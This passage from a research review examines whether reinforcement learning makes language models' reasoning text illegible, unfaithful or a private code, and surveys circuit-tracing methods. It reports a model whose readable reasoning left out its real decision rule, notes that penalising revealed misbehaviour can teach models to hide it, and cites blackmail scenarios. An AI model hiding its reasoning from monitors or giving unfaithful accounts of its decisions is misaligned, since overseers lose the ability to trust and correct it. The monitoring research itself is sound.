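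They also trained the model to answer without reasoning. On tasks where the reasoning ended up with little influence and was too vague for another model to follow, training to answer directly gave accuracy about 5 points higher on average. On the other tasks, training with reasoning gave accuracy about 18 points higher. Models therefore seem to stop using their reasoning text mainly on tasks where it doesn't help.

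The text can also become more important during reinforcement learning if the model starts with a useful way of writing it. Yu and colleagues chose eight tasks on which the reasoning had almost no influence, and first gave the model supervised training on a few worked explanations without final answers. With 64 explanations, the influence of its reasoning rose to about 0.4 during reinforcement learning, compared with about 0.05 without this supervised training, and accuracy ended higher.

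Dalton provides another counterexample. Hiding statements about carries changed the predictions of the preference-trained and reinforcement-trained versions of Olmo-3 more than those of the earlier supervised version. The training stages differed in data as well as method, so reward may not be the cause. The preference-trained version was also no more accurate, despite its greater sensitivity.

Some tasks require a model to keep relying on the text it writes. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on what any ordinary transformer can do without the content of its reasoning, however long it trains. One of their tasks gives a sequence of rotations and asks which of 60 orientations results. For long enough sequences, a model of fixed depth can do almost no better than guess unless it writes intermediate results. Small transformers trained by reinforcement learning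 solved 71% to 80% of problems with 32 rotations. When the researchers replaced the written steps with uninformative text, accuracy fell to between 1.4% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing.

The limit matters only for long sequences. Without written steps, two-layer models could follow about 8 rotations, four-layer models about 30, and eight-layer models about 110. The loan decision depends on one word in the prompt, so a model could eventually learn to make it without using the text it generates. But on long rotation problems, the final answer must keep depending on the written steps, so reward can continue to train the circuits that write them.

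## Does reinforcement learning turn reasoning text into a private code?

Reinforcement learning can make a model's reasoning hard for people to read, but no study has yet shown that the strange text is a code the model relies on. Some of it may be useless text that training reinforced by accident, and in one well-known case a badly configured server probably produced the gibberish.

A reward for correct answers doesn't depend on whether people can read the reasoning. In the bit example, the reversed code received the same reward as the plain one. A model could therefore develop words that only its own later steps can use. Such a private code would be strong evidence that a writer and a reader had adapted to each other. Unreadable text alone is much weaker evidence, since a writer can produce it without any reader using it. A writer and reader that had adapted to each other might also use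 ordinary English.

### Strange words in reasoning text

OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, often wrote words such as "overshadow", "vantage" and "illusions" where they made no apparent sense, sometimes in long repetitive strings. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) notes that o3 used "marinade" 8,344 times as often on science questions as people do in ordinary text, and "overshadow" about 60,000 times as often.

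Later OpenAI models have sometimes mixed languages. In tests reported in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, the safety lab Apollo Research found that 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in the surrounding English sentence, and were more common when the reasoning was stuck in a loop.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 describes the model's reasoning as somewhat denser, more jargon-heavy and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. Anthropic also reviewed several hundred thousand training transcripts. *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?* quotes a passage from the card that reports illegible reasoning during long rollouts in a few training environments. The model used invented jargon, odd punctuation and emojis, then typically returned to normal language shortly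 before it called a tool or answered a person.

The published excerpt seems to be a plan of moves in a solitaire card game. It contains card symbols, column labels such as "t2", arrows, and skull emojis that apparently mark dead ends. Someone who knew the game could probably decode much of it, so it looks more like shorthand than an arbitrary code.

### A result that depended on the server

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) made the broadest comparison, covering 14 models. It reports that DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often produced nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters before giving a coherent final answer. Claude models' reasoning was more legible. Within a family of models trained the same way, larger models tended to be less legible, and harder questions produced less legible reasoning.

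The results for R1 have not held up. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026), the blogger nostalgebraist reused the original study's code and 100 science questions but ran R1 on a different company's servers. As in the original study, the model answered each question three times and GPT-4o rated the reasoning, giving higher scores to less legible text.

| Company running R1 | Average illegibility | Samples scoring 7 or more | Correct | Incorrect |
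|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targon (original study) | 4.3 | 20.3% | 36.6% | 40.3% |
| Novita (repeat) | 2.3 | 0% | 40.5% | 28.8% |

The remaining answers in each row were partly correct. No sample in the repeat scored above 5. On the questions where the original reasoning averaged 7 or more, 78% of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48% in the repeat. Both companies apparently compressed the model's weights to 8 bits, so compression alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The model gave better answers when its text was readable, which suggests that the original server was running it incorrectly.

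The study's author, who posts online as Jozdien, accepted that bad server configurations had contaminated the results and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. Jozdien still defends part of the paper, arguing that illegible reasoning could help a model compared with no reasoning, even if legible reasoning would help more. In a separate test with 100 samples for each of 100 questions, legibility correlated very little with correctness overall. nostalgebraist agreed that the repeat of the study had not compared illegible reasoning with stopping early.

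The paper tested this by cutting the reasoning off at a legibility threshold and making the model answer from what it had written so far. Accuracy fell by 53%, which the paper cites as evidence that the illegible part contributes to the answer. But the cut removed everything the model would have written next, including the chance to do more computation, so accuracy could have fallen even if no later step used the strange words. A test for a code would need to keep the text the same length and change only those words.

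### What each explanation predicts

A private code is one of at least four possible explanations for strange text:

- **Shared code:** the writer uses words in an unusual way that the reader has learned to use.
- **Leftovers:** the words have no use, but they appeared in successful rollouts and training reinforced them.
- **Extra computation:** the model benefits from running more forward passes, and the particular word matters little.
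- **Drift:** the wording changes because nothing holds it in place, and the new wording works no better than the old.

These explanations make different predictions about what happens when a researcher changes the text and lets the model continue.

| Explanation | Delete the strange words | Replace them with unrelated words | Translate them into plain English | Give the text to another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
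| Shared code | large loss | large loss | loss, if the translation misses the private meaning | little benefit until that model learns the code |
| Leftovers | little or no loss | little or no loss | little or no loss | no benefit from the words |
| Extra computation | some loss | little loss | little loss at the same length | benefit only if that model can use extra passes |
| Drift | the same loss as for ordinary words | the same loss as for ordinary words | little or no loss | benefit where the meaning is still clear |

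The first column alone can be misleading, because a model may do worse on any text that differs from what it normally writes. In a comment on 1a3orn's essay, Jozdien pointed out that this effect is hard to separate from a real loss of information. A fair test would also delete or replace ordinary words and compare how much performance drops.

1a3orn's essay has two more explanations. One is that the strange words help without conveying a message, because a stretch of nonsense pushes unproductive reasoning further back in the text and so helps the model try something new. If so, strange words should come in large blocks, and models with tools should write fewer of them, because tool output also breaks up the text. The other is that the words are slips that occur when two learned habits conflict on an unusual problem.

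A commenter on the essay, Adele Lopez, reports silently chanting "math math math" to get into the right frame of mind for mathematics. A token could similarly switch a model into a useful mode. Deleting that token would then hurt the model's performance, even though it contained no intermediate result. One circuit would still be writing a token that another reads, but the message would be much simpler than a language.

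### How training could reinforce a useless word

The leftovers explanation follows *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, which argues that training preserves text that accompanied success without contributing to it. 1a3orn compares this to an athlete who wins a few important games in red socks and keeps wearing them.

Reinforcement learning can make a word more common even if no later step uses it. Suppose a model uses a good method in half of its rollouts and a poor one in the rest. It writes "marinade" after the good method 40% of the time and after the poor one 10% of the time, and the word never affects the answer. The word appears in 25% of rollouts. If training raises the good method's share to 95% and the word's rate after each method stays the same, it will appear in 38.5%.

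This effect can't raise the frequency above 40%, the rate at which the word follows the good method. Once the model has used that method, the rollout will probably earn a positive advantage whether or not the word appears. If the advantage is 1 and the model writes the word with probability 0.2, the update raises the word's score by 0.8 one time in five and lowers it by 0.2 the other four times, so the average change is zero.

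The simplest version of the red-socks account is incomplete, because success reinforces leaving the word out as well as writing it. Something else has to make the word more common. Chance could, since training uses a limited number of rollouts and the updates don't cancel exactly. Once the word appears almost every time, the model rarely samples a rollout without it, so there is little to reverse the change. Shared weights could also make the word more common, if the components that produce the good method also promote the word.

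Researchers at Meta described a similar pattern in the training of a coding model, in a passage quoted in the comments on 1a3orn's essay. Gibberish usually lowered the reward and became less common at first, but it could increase later when some successful rollouts happened to contain it. This was especially likely when the model worked as a software engineering agent, because those rollouts are long and have more room for text that doesn't affect the outcome.

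The loan experiment offers more direct evidence that correlation with success shapes the text. When the researchers repeated it with other hidden rules, models tended to mention an attribute, such as income, more often after training if their use of it had correlated with correct decisions beforehand, and less often if it had correlated with wrong ones. For example, a rule that approves only applicants with negative net income conflicts with what the model would normally write about income. Text that ignores or plays down income then correlates with success, even though the decision depends on income.

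One objection is that developers often penalise length, which would discourage useless words. A commenter on *Vestigial reasoning in RL* expects few useless words to remain when training penalises length, rewards only outcomes, and uses inputs like those in the test. The author agrees that a length penalty would probably remove them, but warns that it would also push the model to fit more reasoning into fewer tokens. The remaining text could then be more useful to the model and harder for people to read.

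A leftover could also become part of a code. In the invented example, the model used the good method in 80% of the rollouts that contain "marinade" and in 40% of those that don't. A later circuit could learn to check the work more carefully when the word is missing. Training would then reinforce the circuit that writes the word for using it consistently, and the two circuits could start to adapt to each other. 1a3orn also suggests that the causes of strange text may change during training, and that accidental tokens may later acquire a use.

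### Filler tokens can help without carrying a message

In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested whether models can benefit from text that carries no information about the problem. They asked 13 models to answer immediately, without reasoning. In the main comparison, a sequence of numbers from 1 to 100 came before the answer. The sequence was the same for every problem, so it could not contain an intermediate result.

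With this filler, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 71.8% to 81.8% on four-digit multiplication and from 45.8% to 57.0% on multi-step arithmetic. Gemini 3 Flash gained 10.7 points on multi-step arithmetic but only 1 point on multiplication. Some models did not improve. These results support the extra-computation explanation, because they show that a model can improve even when the added tokens contain no information about the problem.

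The choice of filler still mattered. On multiplication, the types of filler that hurt Qwen3-235B most with no worked examples in the prompt helped it most with ten. When Qwen had to count the variables in a piece of code, a list of animals helped much more than Fibonacci numbers did. When the researchers copied activations from the animal run into the Fibonacci run at layers 0 to 30, the model recovered more than 90% of the difference. So some tokens create more useful activations than others, even if they convey no message.

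On multiplication without worked examples, some of the filler's benefit remained even when the filler could not attend to the question, so that part did not come from using the filler to work on the particular problem. The filler may instead have changed how attention was distributed or shifted the positions of later tokens.

Filler tokens allow more computation in parallel, but they can't replace written intermediate results on problems that need many dependent steps, such as the rotation problems of He and colleagues.

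Baherwani and colleagues then trained Qwen3-235B with reinforcement learning and let it write its own filler. On multiplication, the model settled on colours, fruits and the words of the NATO alphabet within about 30 steps. Compared with using no filler, this raised the chance that at least one of eight attempts was correct by only 1.07 percentage points and barely improved accuracy on a single attempt. No advantage from filler persisted at test time. A model can therefore develop strong preferences for certain tokens during reinforcement learning even when those tokens help it little.

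This was only a partial test of whether reward can build a code, because the policy gradient gave credit only to the answer tokens. The choice of filler could change only indirectly, through weights also used to produce the answer. Training therefore gave direct credit to the reader, but not to the writer for helping it.

In another experiment, Baherwani and colleagues gave the model two maths questions and rewarded it for answering the second correctly, but reduced the reward as reasoning about the second question took up a larger share of the text. The model lowered that share by making its text about the first question longer. Removing that text did not lower accuracy on the second question, so the model had not learned to hide useful work on the second question there. But the reward gave it little incentive to do so, because padding raised the reward just as well.

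### Correct answers after meaningless steps

A trace can look like the steps of an algorithm even if the answer doesn't depend on what those steps appear to mean. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models with half a billion parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The training text included the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm that lists the cells it considers and the length of the path to each one, so a program could check whether every step in the model's trace was valid.

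Models trained on correct traces did much better than models trained only on solutions, but they often reached the right solution after an invalid trace. Valmeekam and colleagues then swapped the training traces between mazes, so each trace accompanied a maze it didn't describe. Models trained on the swapped traces performed about as well as those trained on correct traces, and better on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

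The swapped traces contained no useful information about the maze, so training did not reward the models for using them as a record of their search. The benefit must have come from something else, perhaps the extra computation. The models could find the path from the maze description in the prompt, so the task did not require a private code.

GRPO made both kinds of model more accurate without consistently making their traces more valid, and in some cases validity fell while accuracy rose. The model may have given the old symbols new meanings, turning the trace into a private code. It may instead have become better at solving problems directly and continued to write a trace it didn't need. Replacing one trace with another from the same trained model would help to distinguish these possibilities.

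### Is o3's vocabulary a code?

The case for a code is that o3 was highly capable and used the same strange words repeatedly. Reward could have favoured these words if they had become more efficient than English for its reasoning. Private notes can likewise be useful to their writer but unreadable to anyone else.

The long repetitions fit this account poorly, because repeating a phrase many times is an inefficient way to convey information. They also seem to come mostly from a later stage of training. They were far less common in the few available o3 transcripts from after reinforcement learning for capabilities but before safety training, although the model already used some words in unusual ways, including "Redwood" and "Myself". Reward for correct answers may therefore have contributed to the changes in meaning but not to most of the meaningless repetition.

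In an informal test, a researcher asked o3 to explain a string of words that it often uses in its reasoning. The model tried counting letters, forming acronyms and shifting the alphabet, without success. It then began to repeat the string in its reasoning, but didn't make the connection. This suggests that the words had no meaning the model could put into English. But the test doesn't rule out a code, because a reader circuit might use a word in the middle of a calculation even if the model can't explain it.

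1a3orn gives reasons to doubt that o3 was trying to hide its thoughts. The model used "marinade" at 6,943 times the normal rate in tests of its alignment, and even more often on ordinary science questions. A model trying to avoid scrutiny would have more reason to obscure its reasoning in the alignment tests.

The essay also suggests checking whether the frequencies of the strange words follow the Zipf–Mandelbrot law, a pattern in human languages where a few words are very common and most are rare. If they don't, the words are less likely to form a working language. But English that had only drifted would also follow the law, so a match would not distinguish a code from drift.

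When DeepSeek rewarded R1 for staying in one language, the model's performance fell slightly. This is some evidence against pure drift, because the reward should not have lowered performance if mixing languages worked no better than using one. But the drop was small, and an extra objective can disturb training for other reasons.

Another commenter on the typology argued that ordinary word choices could carry a lot of information that people would overlook, so readable text could contain a code too. 1a3orn replied that the choice between "robust" and "reasonable" already conveys a difference in meaning, which a model that has learned English can use. The evidence that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens existing abilities supports this reply, as does the difficulty of teaching models to hide information in their reasoning. The reply does not cover problems where the most useful intermediate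 result has no convenient name in English.

Researchers also disagree about whether unreadable text is the normal result of reinforcement learning. Many models at least as capable as o3 write much clearer reasoning, so o3's style can't be necessary for that level of performance. The usual reply is that developers may have trained those models to write clearly. Anthropic did directly supervise the reasoning text of its earlier models. It says it stopped with Claude 4.5 but still began reinforcement learning from models trained on earlier reasoning traces. If so, a clear starting style can persist through a good deal of training, although the denser text of Mythos 5 suggests that it may change somewhat.

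The best direct evidence on sharing text between models comes from more ordinary cases. Dalton's three versions of Olmo-3 could use the same text, and the original Qwen model in *Sparse but Critical* could continue from the trained version's tokens. A private code should have made both much harder. In these models, at least, reinforcement learning on mathematics seems to have left the text largely in a language that the earlier model could use.

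### When rewards make text harder or easier to read

A reward for the final answer puts no direct pressure on how the model words its reasoning. Developers often add a second reward for the text itself, such as one for brevity. The effect of this second reward depends largely on whether the model can earn both rewards while describing the computation it is doing. It could still do so if rewarded for writing in capital letters, but a severe length penalty might prevent it if the task needs more intermediate results than the model can write clearly in the space allowed.

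In one experiment, a model had to track the state of a coin through a series of flips. When trained with a length penalty that conflicted with this task, it learned to use abbreviations that no longer clearly showed the coin's state. Across this task and a coding task, the text became much less informative to monitors after training with conflicting rewards, but not after training with compatible ones. The conflicting rewards were also harder to optimise, which suggests that models start with a strong tendency to describe their steps plainly. Penalising a model for revealing unwanted behaviour creates a similar conflict, and can teach it to hide the behaviour instead of stopping it.

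Ordinary reward for correct answers can even make reasoning more informative. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two models of 1.5 and 4 billion parameters with GRPO on mathematics, code, science, instruction-following, or a mixture. In most tests, they inserted a hint into a question and asked another model, the monitor, to judge from the reasoning whether the hint had affected the answer. The score multiplied the share of affected cases the monitor caught by the share of unaffected cases it cleared.

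Most of the improvement came early. The average score rose by 0.06 to 0.17 in the first 300 steps, depending on the training data. Over the next 500 steps, the change ranged from a fall of 0.04 to a rise of 0.09. The early figures somewhat overstate the gain because they use the best checkpoint in that period.

Instruction-following data helped most consistently. The 4-billion-parameter model peaked at 0.54 when trained on a mixture without such data and at 0.63 when the mixture included it. Adding a separate instruction-following stage after the first mixture raised the peak to 0.64. Training on science data alone slightly lowered the model's score on science questions. Better task performance did not reliably come with more informative reasoning, and training on very hard problems brought almost no improvement.

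Xiong and colleagues trace the gains mainly to more predictable responses and greater attention to the prompt. They did not find that the answers depended more on the reasoning, and higher scores often went with less attention from the answer to the reasoning. A monitor reads the text from outside the model, so its success shows that the text is informative, not that the model's later computation uses it. This is the distinction Lowe and colleagues drew between signalling and listening.

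### What this means for people who monitor reasoning

The loan model wrote plausible English that left out the real rule, so people monitoring a model can't assume that readable reasoning caused its answer. They also can't assume that strange reasoning has a hidden meaning, since R1's apparent gibberish came largely from a faulty set-up. Researchers should therefore check a model's accuracy on a properly configured server before attributing unreadable text to training.

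Reading the reasoning text is most useful when a task needs more dependent steps than one forward pass can perform. The filler experiments suggest that on shorter tasks, a model may do the important computation in its activations. Baherwani and colleagues decoded information about the answer from activations at the filler positions, so monitors that examine activations might catch some of what a text monitor misses.

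The limit on depth requires the tokens to carry the information, but they don't have to be in English. Long training rollouts deserve particular attention because Anthropic saw Mythos 5's reasoning become illegible in them. Someone who read only what the model wrote to people would have missed this, because the model usually switched back to normal language before it did so.

An overseer can test an interpretation of strange text by replacing the text with a plain English version and letting the model continue from there. If accuracy falls much more than it does after a similar rewrite of ordinary text, the original probably contained something useful that the interpretation missed.

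## Can a circuit be traced through sampled tokens?

In principle, researchers can trace a circuit through sampled tokens by using the policy gradient from reinforcement learning. So far they have used it only to score individual components. Other methods find the components on either side of a token but don't link them. Direct experiments can, but they need thousands of generations to detect a small effect.

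### Circuit discovery in one forward pass

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure for finding a circuit and automates part of it. A researcher chooses a behaviour, a set of prompts that elicit it and a way to measure it, then patches parts of the network to find which ones matter for that behaviour. The researcher treats the network as a graph, with attention heads and multilayer perceptrons as nodes and the routes between them as connections.

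In the addition example, the researcher might pair 478 + 356 with a corrupted prompt, 472 + 356, whose units column produces no carry. Replacing one connection's value with its value on the corrupted prompt shows how much the output depends on that connection. This takes a separate forward pass for every connection, which is slow in a large model.

A gradient can estimate all these effects at once, and Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) made the estimate more reliable by averaging it. Suppose each connection j has a dial z_j, and carries the value

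z_j · v_j(clean) + (1 − z_j) · v_j(corrupted).

The method gives each connection a dial that runs from 0, where the connection carries the corrupted value, to 1, where it works normally. It turns all the dials together from 0 to 1 in small steps, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each dial at every step, and averages each dial's gradients across the steps.

The averaging matters because the gradient at one setting can differ greatly from a connection's full effect. Suppose the model's chance of writing the right digit rises from 0.7% to 99.3% along an S-shaped curve as a dial turns from 0 to 1. At 1 the curve is nearly flat, with a slope of about 0.07, so the connection looks unimportant. The average slope is 0.99, which is the connection's full effect.

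The researcher then keeps the highest-scoring connections until they reproduce enough of the behaviour by themselves, generally at least 80% on new examples.

All of this requires the output to change smoothly with the dials, so, like ordinary backpropagation, it can't trace effects through a sampled token. The researcher can hold the text fixed, as in teacher forcing, but this credits the components that produced the "1" only for their effect through the cached activations, not for the effect of the "1" itself on the tens digit.

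Some methods link the steps at the token level. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) treats each generated token as a separate classification and scores how much each earlier token contributed to it. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes several methods that also follow influence through intermediate generated tokens. Such methods could show that the "1" contributed to the answer, but not which components produced or used it.

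### Policy gradients for components

A proposal published online adapts the policy gradient to this problem by putting the dials in place of the weights:

1. Set every dial to the same value, say 0.3, so that the model is partly corrupted.
2. Let this model write a whole chain of thought, drawing each token from its altered probabilities.
3. Score the result with a loss D, for example 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one.
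4. Compute how a small turn of each dial would change the log-probability of each token in the text. Add these gradients up over the tokens and multiply the total by D.
5. Average over many generations, then repeat at other settings between 0 and 1 and average over those too.

If H_z is the model with its dials at z, and y₁, …, y_T are the tokens it writes, the gradient at one setting is

∇L(z) = E[ D(y) · Σ_t ∇_z log H_z(y_t | y₁, …, y_(t−1)) ],

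and the attribution is the average of ∇L(z) over z = 0, 1/N, 2/N, …, 1. This credits a component for making a useful token more likely, even if the benefit comes hundreds of tokens later. (If D also depends directly on the altered model's probabilities, and not just on the text, the gradient needs a further term, which the proposal leaves out.)

### Separate dials for writing and reading

A component can have one dial for the whole generation or a different dial for each step. The bit example shows the difference. Suppose the same component helps the model to write the token and to read it. When it works normally, the writer and the reader each copy with probability 0.9. Corrupting it at either step lowers that step's probability to 0.5. With a dial z_w for the writing step and a dial z_r for the reading step, the chance of a right answer is

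0.5 + 0.32 · z_w · z_r.

If a single dial controls both steps, its average gradient is 0.32. This equals the component's whole effect, a rise in success from 50% to 82%, but we can't tell from it which step produced the effect. If each step has its own dial and the two are turned together, the average gradient for each is 0.16.

Two independent contributions of 16 percentage points each would produce the same scores. A researcher can tell the cases apart by leaving the writing dial at 0 and turning up only the reading dial. This would add 16 points if the contributions were independent, but nothing if one writes a token that the other reads, because the token carries no information when the writing dial is at 0.

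A dial for the writing step also separates the component's two routes to later steps. In the sum over tokens, the term for the token written at that step measures the effect of changing which token appears, and the terms for later tokens measure the effect of the cached activations the component left.

Tracing a circuit through sampled tokens is difficult because the same step can appear at different positions. The carry might be the 12th token in one generation and the 15th in another, and a corrupted model might not write it at all. A dial could be tied to the word "carry" wherever it appears, but it would then not capture the component's influence on whether the model writes that word.

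### Long generations and the first implementation

The proposal's author had not implemented it. Standard software for fast text generation could not easily mix clean and corrupted activations. A commenter also doubted that it would work on long chains of thought, where changing one token can make the rest of the text very different.

The author replied that if the average outcome is chaotic, no method can estimate it well. The average might instead change smoothly while this particular estimate of its gradient is noisy, in which case direct ablation with many new generations could be more accurate. *Sparse but Critical* found that accuracy changed gradually as more token swaps were allowed, which gives some support for a smooth average. Noise is still a serious problem, because every token adds a term to the sum whether or not the token matters. If the terms are about equally noisy, a text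 ten times as long needs about ten times as many generations for the same precision.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have since put a similar idea into practice in *From Outcome to Representation*. Their method, integrated policy gradient, scores neurons or features in the residual stream. It scales each one from zero to its normal value in ten steps and uses groups of three or five generations per problem. Scoring a 1.5-billion-parameter model took two hours on one GPU.

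The scores identify components that affect accuracy. Switching off the highest-scoring features lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 63.0% to 28.8%, while switching off random ones lowered it to 59.8%. Li and colleagues also compared their scores with a direct test, in which they zeroed random groups of neurons during generation and selected the groups whose removal did the most damage. The share of top neurons that matched those from the direct test was 30% in a model that wrote about 550 tokens per problem and 25% in one that wrote about 4,000. A random choice would match about 6%, and three older attribution methods reached at most 9%.

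The small drop at seven times the length is encouraging, but the models also differed in other ways. Most of the top neurons still did not match, perhaps partly because the direct test is also noisy.

Integrated policy gradient is simpler than the proposal in ways that matter for finding a writer and a reader. Its main formula samples text from the intact model at every setting, so it leaves out the different texts that a partly corrupted model would write. It also scores components rather than connections and adds each component's scores over all steps, so a neuron that helped both to write a carry and to use it would get a single score, like the 0.32 in the bit example.

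Averaging over generations can also merge different mechanisms. A model might read the written carry in some generations and recompute it from the prompt in others. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) shows how easily such merging could go unnoticed in a single forward pass. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box, and looked for one circuit. The circuit they found reproduced 92% of the model's behaviour on addition and 70% on the boxes, although a circuit found on addition alone was useless for the boxes. They suggest grouping examples with similar attribution scores before looking for circuits, and researchers could do the same with generations.

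### Circuits for sentences and single steps

Other researchers avoid the sampled token by tracing smaller pieces of fixed text. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds a separate graph for each reasoning step, linking input tokens to features and features to the next token. When Shen, Tan and colleagues ran this method on an 8-billion-parameter model in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026), it ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte processor for two of four datasets.

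Shen and colleagues trace only a few tokens in each sentence. They discard tokens the model predicted with near certainty, then replace each remaining token, have the model rewrite the rest of the sentence, and measure how much the meaning and the model's next predictions change. The tokens with the most influence go into the sentence's circuit. This selection reduced the number of traced tokens by 62% to 69% and peak memory by about half.

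The method was meant to detect reasoning text that doesn't match the model's computation, and it did so with 69% to 78% accuracy. Choosing tokens by uncertainty alone lowered accuracy by 10 points on average, so the replacement test evidently adds useful information. But the method connects sentences by order and similarity, not by tracing cause and effect. If the model wrote a carry in one sentence and used it two sentences later, the method would show no causal connection between the two circuits.

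Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, came closer to finding both a writer and a reader. After seeing worked examples, their models drew conclusions from a list of facts and rules. At each step, a model wrote a premise, decided whether to add another, and then wrote which rule to apply. The researchers made pairs of equal-length texts in which changing a fact or rule changed the correct token, then patched attention heads between the two texts.

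Patching 30 of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, at the position just before the model chooses a premise, restored nearly all of its preference for the right one. These heads are part of a writer. In another test, the researchers changed the premise already written in the reasoning and looked for heads that used it to choose the rule. Those heads are part of a reader for the same token. One head, in layer 17, helped with both choices, so the writer and the reader share at least one component.

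Nguyen and colleagues kept the text fixed in both tests, so they did not show that disturbing the writer changes the rule by changing the premise. In another test, they switched off about 3% of heads, chosen for all three decisions, and let the models write freely. The share of correct steps fell almost to zero, far lower than when they switched off random heads in the same layers. But this test disabled both the writer and the reader at every step.

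Another approach copies activations directly to the end of the text. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) took the output of each attention head at each token of a worked solution and inserted it at the answer position of a run without reasoning. Inserting one head's output had little effect, but inserting the outputs of a group of heads moved the answer towards the one the model gave with reasoning. Because the activations skip the text in between, the experiment shows what information they contain but not whether the written tokens carried it. The method is also slow, taking about 30 seconds per token position in a model with half a billion parameters, so 4,000 tokens would take about 33 hours.

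### The cost of direct tests

Direct ablation needs no gradient. The researcher switches off a component, lets the model write many new answers, and compares their accuracy with that of the intact model. Mistakes in the ablation can still spoil the result. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) reports that a natural way to program it zeroes values after the layer has already mixed the outputs of its heads. The effects measured this way were almost uncorrelated with those from a corrected version (0.06), and the two versions shared none of their five most important heads. The paper recommends comparing each result with the effects of ablating random heads and heads from the same layer, on examples not used to choose the heads.

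Small effects need many generations. To detect a difference between accuracies p₁ and p₂ four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each condition needs about

n = 7.84 · [p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)] / (p₁−p₂)²

generations. Telling 50% from 55% takes about 1,560 per condition, while telling 50% from 70% takes about 90. With 4,000 tokens per generation, testing all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B for a 5-point effect would take about 6.4 billion tokens, even if every head shared the same intact comparison. About 50 heads would also seem to matter by chance if none did.

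A sensible plan is therefore to shortlist components with a gradient method and test only those directly. Testing 30 heads would take about 190 million tokens, and starting every generation just before the token of interest would reduce that number further.

When an experiment changes the text, a replacement token should be one the model sometimes samples, because the model may ignore or correct text it would never have written. *Thought Branches* compared handwritten insertions with sentences the model itself had produced at the same point, in scenarios where models might resort to blackmail. The handwritten insertions had effects close to zero, while the model's own sentences had much larger effects. With 100 new generations per sentence, the paper's method can detect a difference of about 20 points for any one sentence.

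### What a complete trace would contain

A complete trace would identify the writer, the token and the reader, and show that changing only the token removes the writer's effect. None of the methods above has done all of this for even one token.

Long addition offers a simple test. When a model writes "carry 1", the circuit that produces the "1" runs at the word "carry", so a researcher can change the "1" without altering that circuit's cached activations. The researcher can also keep the "1" and replace those activations with ones from a sum without a carry. For 478 + 356, the tens digit should then be 3 if the model gets the carry from the text and 2 if it gets it from the replaced activations.

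| Writer's activations | Written token | Tens digit if the model uses the token | If it uses the writer's cached activations | If it recomputes the carry from the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| carry | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| carry | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| no carry | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| no carry | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

To find the reader, the researcher would look for components whose removal means the tens digit no longer depends on the token. The model should still be able to add two digits without these components, since otherwise the ablation may just have broken its arithmetic.

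Many effects won't pass through a single token. In another experiment, *Thought Branches* took reasoning that a model had written after a misleading hint and added it, one sentence at a time, to a prompt without the hint. The model became more likely to give the hinted answer as more sentences were added, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. Tracing that influence would require following many small choices of wording, each of which might change the answer's probability too little to detect with 1,500 generations.

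## What evidence would show that two circuits co-evolved?

The best evidence would come from freezing either the writer circuit or the reader circuit during training and finding that the other develops differently. Tests on saved checkpoints take less compute and can rule out simpler explanations first. Researchers have done parts of several of these tests, but no study seems to have run the full set on a language model trained with reinforcement learning.

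### Crossing checkpoints

A crossing test shows whether the part of a model that reads its reasoning works unusually well with text from the part that writes it. The researcher saves checkpoints throughout reinforcement learning and has each one write reasoning for the same problems. Every checkpoint then answers from every other checkpoint's text. The reading checkpoint computes its own cached activations from that text, so the writing checkpoint can influence it only through the tokens. Because one checkpoint does all the writing and another all the reading, an improvement in reading can't be mistaken for an improvement in writing, as it could in the token swaps of *Sparse but Critical*.

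Suppose the first and last checkpoints give these invented results:

| | Base reader | Trained reader |
|---|---|---|
| Base text | 30% | 40% |
| Trained text | 50% | 75% |

The trained text adds 20 points for the base reader, and the trained reader adds 10 points on the base text. If these gains simply added together, the trained pair would reach 30 + 20 + 10 = 60%. It reaches 75%, so the other 15 points, which statisticians call an interaction, come from the match between the text and the reader. With 1,000 independent attempts in each cell, the standard error of the interaction would be about 3 points.

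Percentage points are an awkward scale because accuracy can't exceed 100%. If the base pair scored 50% and each change alone raised that to 80%, separate gains would predict 110%. Log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), avoid this problem. In the example, the interaction in log-odds is

1.10 − 0 − (−0.41) + (−0.85) = 0.66.

The trained pair's odds of a correct answer are therefore about 1.9 times what separate gains would predict.

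### Other reasons for a good match

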